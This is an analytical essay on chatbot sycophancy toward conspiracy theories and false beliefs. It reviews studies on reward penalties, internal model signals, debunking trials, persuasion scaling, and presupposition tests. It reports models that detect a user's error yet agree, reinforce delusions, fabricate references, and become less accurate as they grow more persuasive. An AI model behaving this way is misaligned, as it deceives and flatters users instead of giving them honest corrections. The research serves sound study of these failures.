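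A stronger remedy is for developers to train against sycophancy even when users reward it. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block launches over bad behavior even when user tests look good. Later models such as GPT-5 reinforce delusions less than GPT-4o, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from these changes.

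Differences between companies also suggest that developers have a choice, and that post-training doesn't have to produce a validator. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 post-trained models the same messages without any personal profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end.

As a correction, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, where raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the advantage and keep agreement at its starting rate of 50%. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model this way.

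To apply the penalty, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. That is fairly easy when a user names the wrong capital of France. It is much harder when a user's suspicion about vaccine storage grows over twenty messages and the chatbot supports it through what it emphasizes, without saying the user is right.

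## Whether the chatbots that agree lack the ability to correct

Training can teach an assistant to withhold a correction only if the assistant could have given one. The capability to correct includes at least three abilities, and a validator could lack any of them.

A user might think the flag in the moon landing photos is waving in the wind. A model with the relevant knowledge can recall that a rod held the flag out. If it can also argue, it can use this fact to answer the user's point and find another if the user isn't satisfied. Noticing a false assumption is harder to test because the model has to do it without being asked. If the user requests a caption for "this photo from the film studio", the model has to recognize that the request falsely assumes the photo was staged and that a correction would help.

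A model could also detect the error and write the caption anyway because its training favored going along with users. The fault would then be in its goal, but the user would see the same uncorrected caption.

### Why missing knowledge is an unlikely cause

GPT-4o argued well for or against conspiracy theories, depending on its instructions, and it dropped most of its false claims when researchers demanded accuracy. If a default version goes along with one of these theories, it probably has the facts and arguments to rebut it.

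Experiments on the inner workings of models support this. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in twelve openly available models. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded when a user gave a wrong answer to a trivia question. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in a small Google model, the rate at which it agreed with wrong answers rose from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy in judging statements presented on their own hardly changed (69% before, 70% after).

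Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly describes sycophancy as learned knowledge being overridden in a model's deeper layers. But a model may have an internal signal that an answer is wrong without being able to explain why, and Pandey tested single messages, not conversations.

The argument from debunking is incomplete because the theories differed. People in the debunking trials mostly brought well-known theories that others had already rebutted at length. Some of the conversations in which GPT-4o behaved badly concerned vaguer suspicions, such as a hidden operator behind a set of news posts. A model might be good at repeating existing rebuttals but have little to offer against a theory too new to have any.

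### Debunking with other models and fewer facts

Models from companies other than OpenAI can also debunk conspiracy theories. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The participants were 1,224 American adults who believed at least one antisemitic theory, such as the claim that Jewish families manipulate world events. The system prompt resembled the one from the 2024 trial, but it also told Claude to make the strongest case it could and not to be "obsequious or sycophantic". Every debunking conversation included this line, so we can't tell whether Claude needed it.

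Belief fell by 13.1 points more with the debunking chatbot than in a control group that discussed working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 9.3 points more with the debunking chatbot than with this warning alone, so most of the effect did not come from learning that an AI disapproved.

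In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4, and was 70.3 about a month later among those who returned. The conversation had less effect on the quarter of participants who believed antisemitic theories most strongly. On average, it did not change how favorably people saw Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, favorability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group.

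These theories are old, so Claude could draw on decades of rebuttals. The experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings test the ability to argue more directly. The researchers used Gemini models whose training had ended before the shootings, so the models couldn't have learned any rebuttals in advance. The system prompt included a summary of the known facts, with separate entries for claims that investigators had debunked and for open questions. This summary was Gemini's only source of information about the event in the Trump experiment, while in the Kirk experiment Gemini could also check facts on the web.

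The table shows how much further belief fell with the debunking chatbot than in each comparison group.

| Subject | Model | Believers | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with information but no debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | 13.1 points | 9.3 points (warning) |
| Trump shooting | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (fact sheet) |
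| Kirk shooting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (fact sheet) |

By subtraction, the fact sheets lowered belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points relative to the unrelated chat. New Atlas reported that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective, but that ratio is unreliable because it divides by this small number. The gap itself still suggests that Gemini added something to the facts. Some of its advantage may come from the conversation, which took about seven minutes, holding people's attention for longer than a list would.

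The comparison with the fact sheet is less certain in the Trump experiment, where 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation and nobody quit in the fact-sheet group. When the researchers made the most pessimistic assumptions about who had quit, they could no longer rule out that the chatbot did no better than the fact sheet. The Kirk result held when they ran the same check.

According to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Gemini argued differently when fewer facts were available. Investigators knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the share of Gemini's sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in debunking conversations about classic theories. Gemini more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible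 sources. It did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because one barely existed. More was known about Kirk's killer, and Gemini argued about that case much as earlier chatbots had about classic theories.

A default assistant could use the same approach with a suspicion nobody has investigated. It can ask what evidence there is for a hidden operator and say that an unanswered question isn't evidence of a plot, without having to prove that no operator exists. There is weak evidence that this caution can carry over to other events. Two months later, people who had debated the first Trump shooting had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. But the debate about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

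In 34 cases in the Kirk study, Gemini also wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions contained the facts. Because its training ended before the shooting and its task was to debunk, it may have treated the murder itself as a false rumor. Without current facts, a chatbot may correct people who are right. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) describes social media users who asked ordinary chatbots for reliable updates on the shooting and got contradictory or inaccurate answers.

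### What size adds and what training adds

If validators lacked the ability to argue, larger models should be much better at it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They instructed 19 models to persuade people on 707 political issues and measured agreement on a 0–100 scale. To isolate the effect of size, they gave the same post-training to a group of openly available models of different sizes.

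Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points of persuasion across all the models, and 1.8 among those with identical post-training.

Post-training could matter more than model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers considered the two equal in size. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need roughly 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone.

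Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. When it picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the openly available models' persuasive effect rose by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Training the models to imitate successful conversations barely increased it.

Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points compared with 8.3). Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less effective. Giving the model information about the individual added about half a point, which suggests that the participant's belief rating in the debunking prompt probably mattered less than the request for evidence. However, a person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory may be more useful to a chatbot than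 their reasons for a policy opinion.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When instructed to provide facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, its claims were about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version's. Choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the openly available models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

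The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many claims, and the researchers think errors may have been a byproduct of that. Anyone who instructs a debunker to give more facts should therefore also instruct it to be accurate.

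The experiments measured political persuasion by models instructed to persuade, so they can't show how willing a model is to correct someone without being told to.

### Where models do lack facts

Chatbots sometimes get the facts wrong. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each for an audit in *BMJ Open*. According to HealthDay (2026), experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). An answer was problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead people toward ineffective treatment or harm. The differences in overall quality between the chatbots could have been due to chance.

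BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, so these rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The models are also nearly two years old. But some of the errors are hard to explain by a tendency to please users. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, and users don't benefit from invented ones.

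The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They also did much better on closed questions, which often had one correct answer, than on open-ended ones, which produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Perhaps the models had learned the relevant facts but used them only when a question required a definite answer. But the two formats used different questions, so the open-ended ones may have been harder.

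Newer models still make such mistakes, but the results depend heavily on the topic and the model. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports that 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. References also remain a weakness. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports fabrication rates of 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

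An assistant that tries to correct a believer could still fail by citing a study that doesn't exist, since a suspicious person may well look it up. This risk is greater for obscure theories than for the claim that the moon landing was faked.

### Noticing without being told

Unlike a debunking chatbot, a default assistant has to identify which claim to dispute. In a long conversation, each message may be reasonable on its own, so a model that debunks well on request may still miss the problem when unprompted.

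The closest controlled evidence comes from single questions. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each into five messages, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that supports the claim. They then tested the same models with reasoning switched on or off. (Reasoning means that a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.)

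Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only about 2 to 11 percentage points. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, counting neutral replies as failures. When the user demanded a supporting article, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. A model's knowledge of a claim doesn't change with the user's wording, so the rise in agreement must have another cause.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of these, the model expressed uncertainty before supporting the claim. In 43%, it chose supportive information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. These models seem to have detected at least some of the problems. But they also made small factual errors as they gathered support and built later steps on them, so gaps in knowledge contributed too. All of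 these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

A model might also detect a conflict and resolve it badly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by taking multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and adding a claim that a wrong option was right. The models often switched to the wrong answer when the user made the claim, and more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

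According to one account, sycophancy is partly a failure to weigh evidence. A model has to revise its answers when it gets good new information, but it gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. If so, believers who cite a "leaked memo" may get more agreement than those who only state an opinion. People with conspiracy theories often cite sources.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether approval mattered by telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that models agree only when they expect the user to see the answer. Approval training could still be a cause, because a habit learned from users' ratings could persist when no user is there to rate the answer. The researchers also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness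 counted, which may have weakened any effect of the audience.

A model that resists users isn't necessarily good at weighing evidence. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 often kept its answer when it should have changed it. A model like that might reject an unfounded conspiracy theory but also dismiss newly released documents that confirm a real plot.

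Some models can detect validation in a long conversation when asked to look for it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5's grades matched the human ranking of the two ChatGPT versions, although ChatGPT-5 had reinforced delusions in some of those conversations. GPT-5.2 detected warning signs in messages from Lee, the invented deluded user, without being asked, but a calm believer shows fewer of those signs.

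### More knowledge or different training

Newer models often correct users more than older ones did. We can't learn why from the usual comparisons, because developers typically change a model's size, data and post-training together when they release a new one. For example, OpenAI hasn't released a model with GPT-5's knowledge and GPT-4o's post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues ran into the same problem when they found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

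The best comparisons hold the underlying model fixed. According to Pandey, Meta built Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B on the same base model and changed only the post-training. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the heads that respond to false statements remained largely the same. By contrast, Zephyr, which is Mistral-7B with further preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original.

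Pandey then trained two small models to be less sycophantic, using only 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to trivia questions. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 28% to 2% in one model and from 52% to 28% in the other. A thousand trivia questions can't have taught either model much about the world, so the training must mostly have changed how the models used what they already knew.

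Extra knowledge should make a chatbot's corrections better when it gives them, especially on obscure subjects. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' models with identical post-training, the larger ones made more accurate claims. But even GPT-4 Turbo knew enough about famous theories to change people's minds, so different training is more likely than extra knowledge to explain why recent models correct those theories more.

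This conclusion is less certain for long conversations, because Pandey's comparisons used single trivia questions. A better test would start with a small and a large base model and train two versions of each, one rewarded for approval and the other for accuracy. Researchers could then ask all four models about a theory neutrally, tell them to debunk it, and have a simulated believer introduce it gradually over twenty messages. If a model failed only in the gradual conversation, they could show it the transcript and ask whether anything in it was false. If the model found the errors, it would have had the knowledge to correct them, and its failure to correct them during the conversation would have to come from its training or from not checking the claims.
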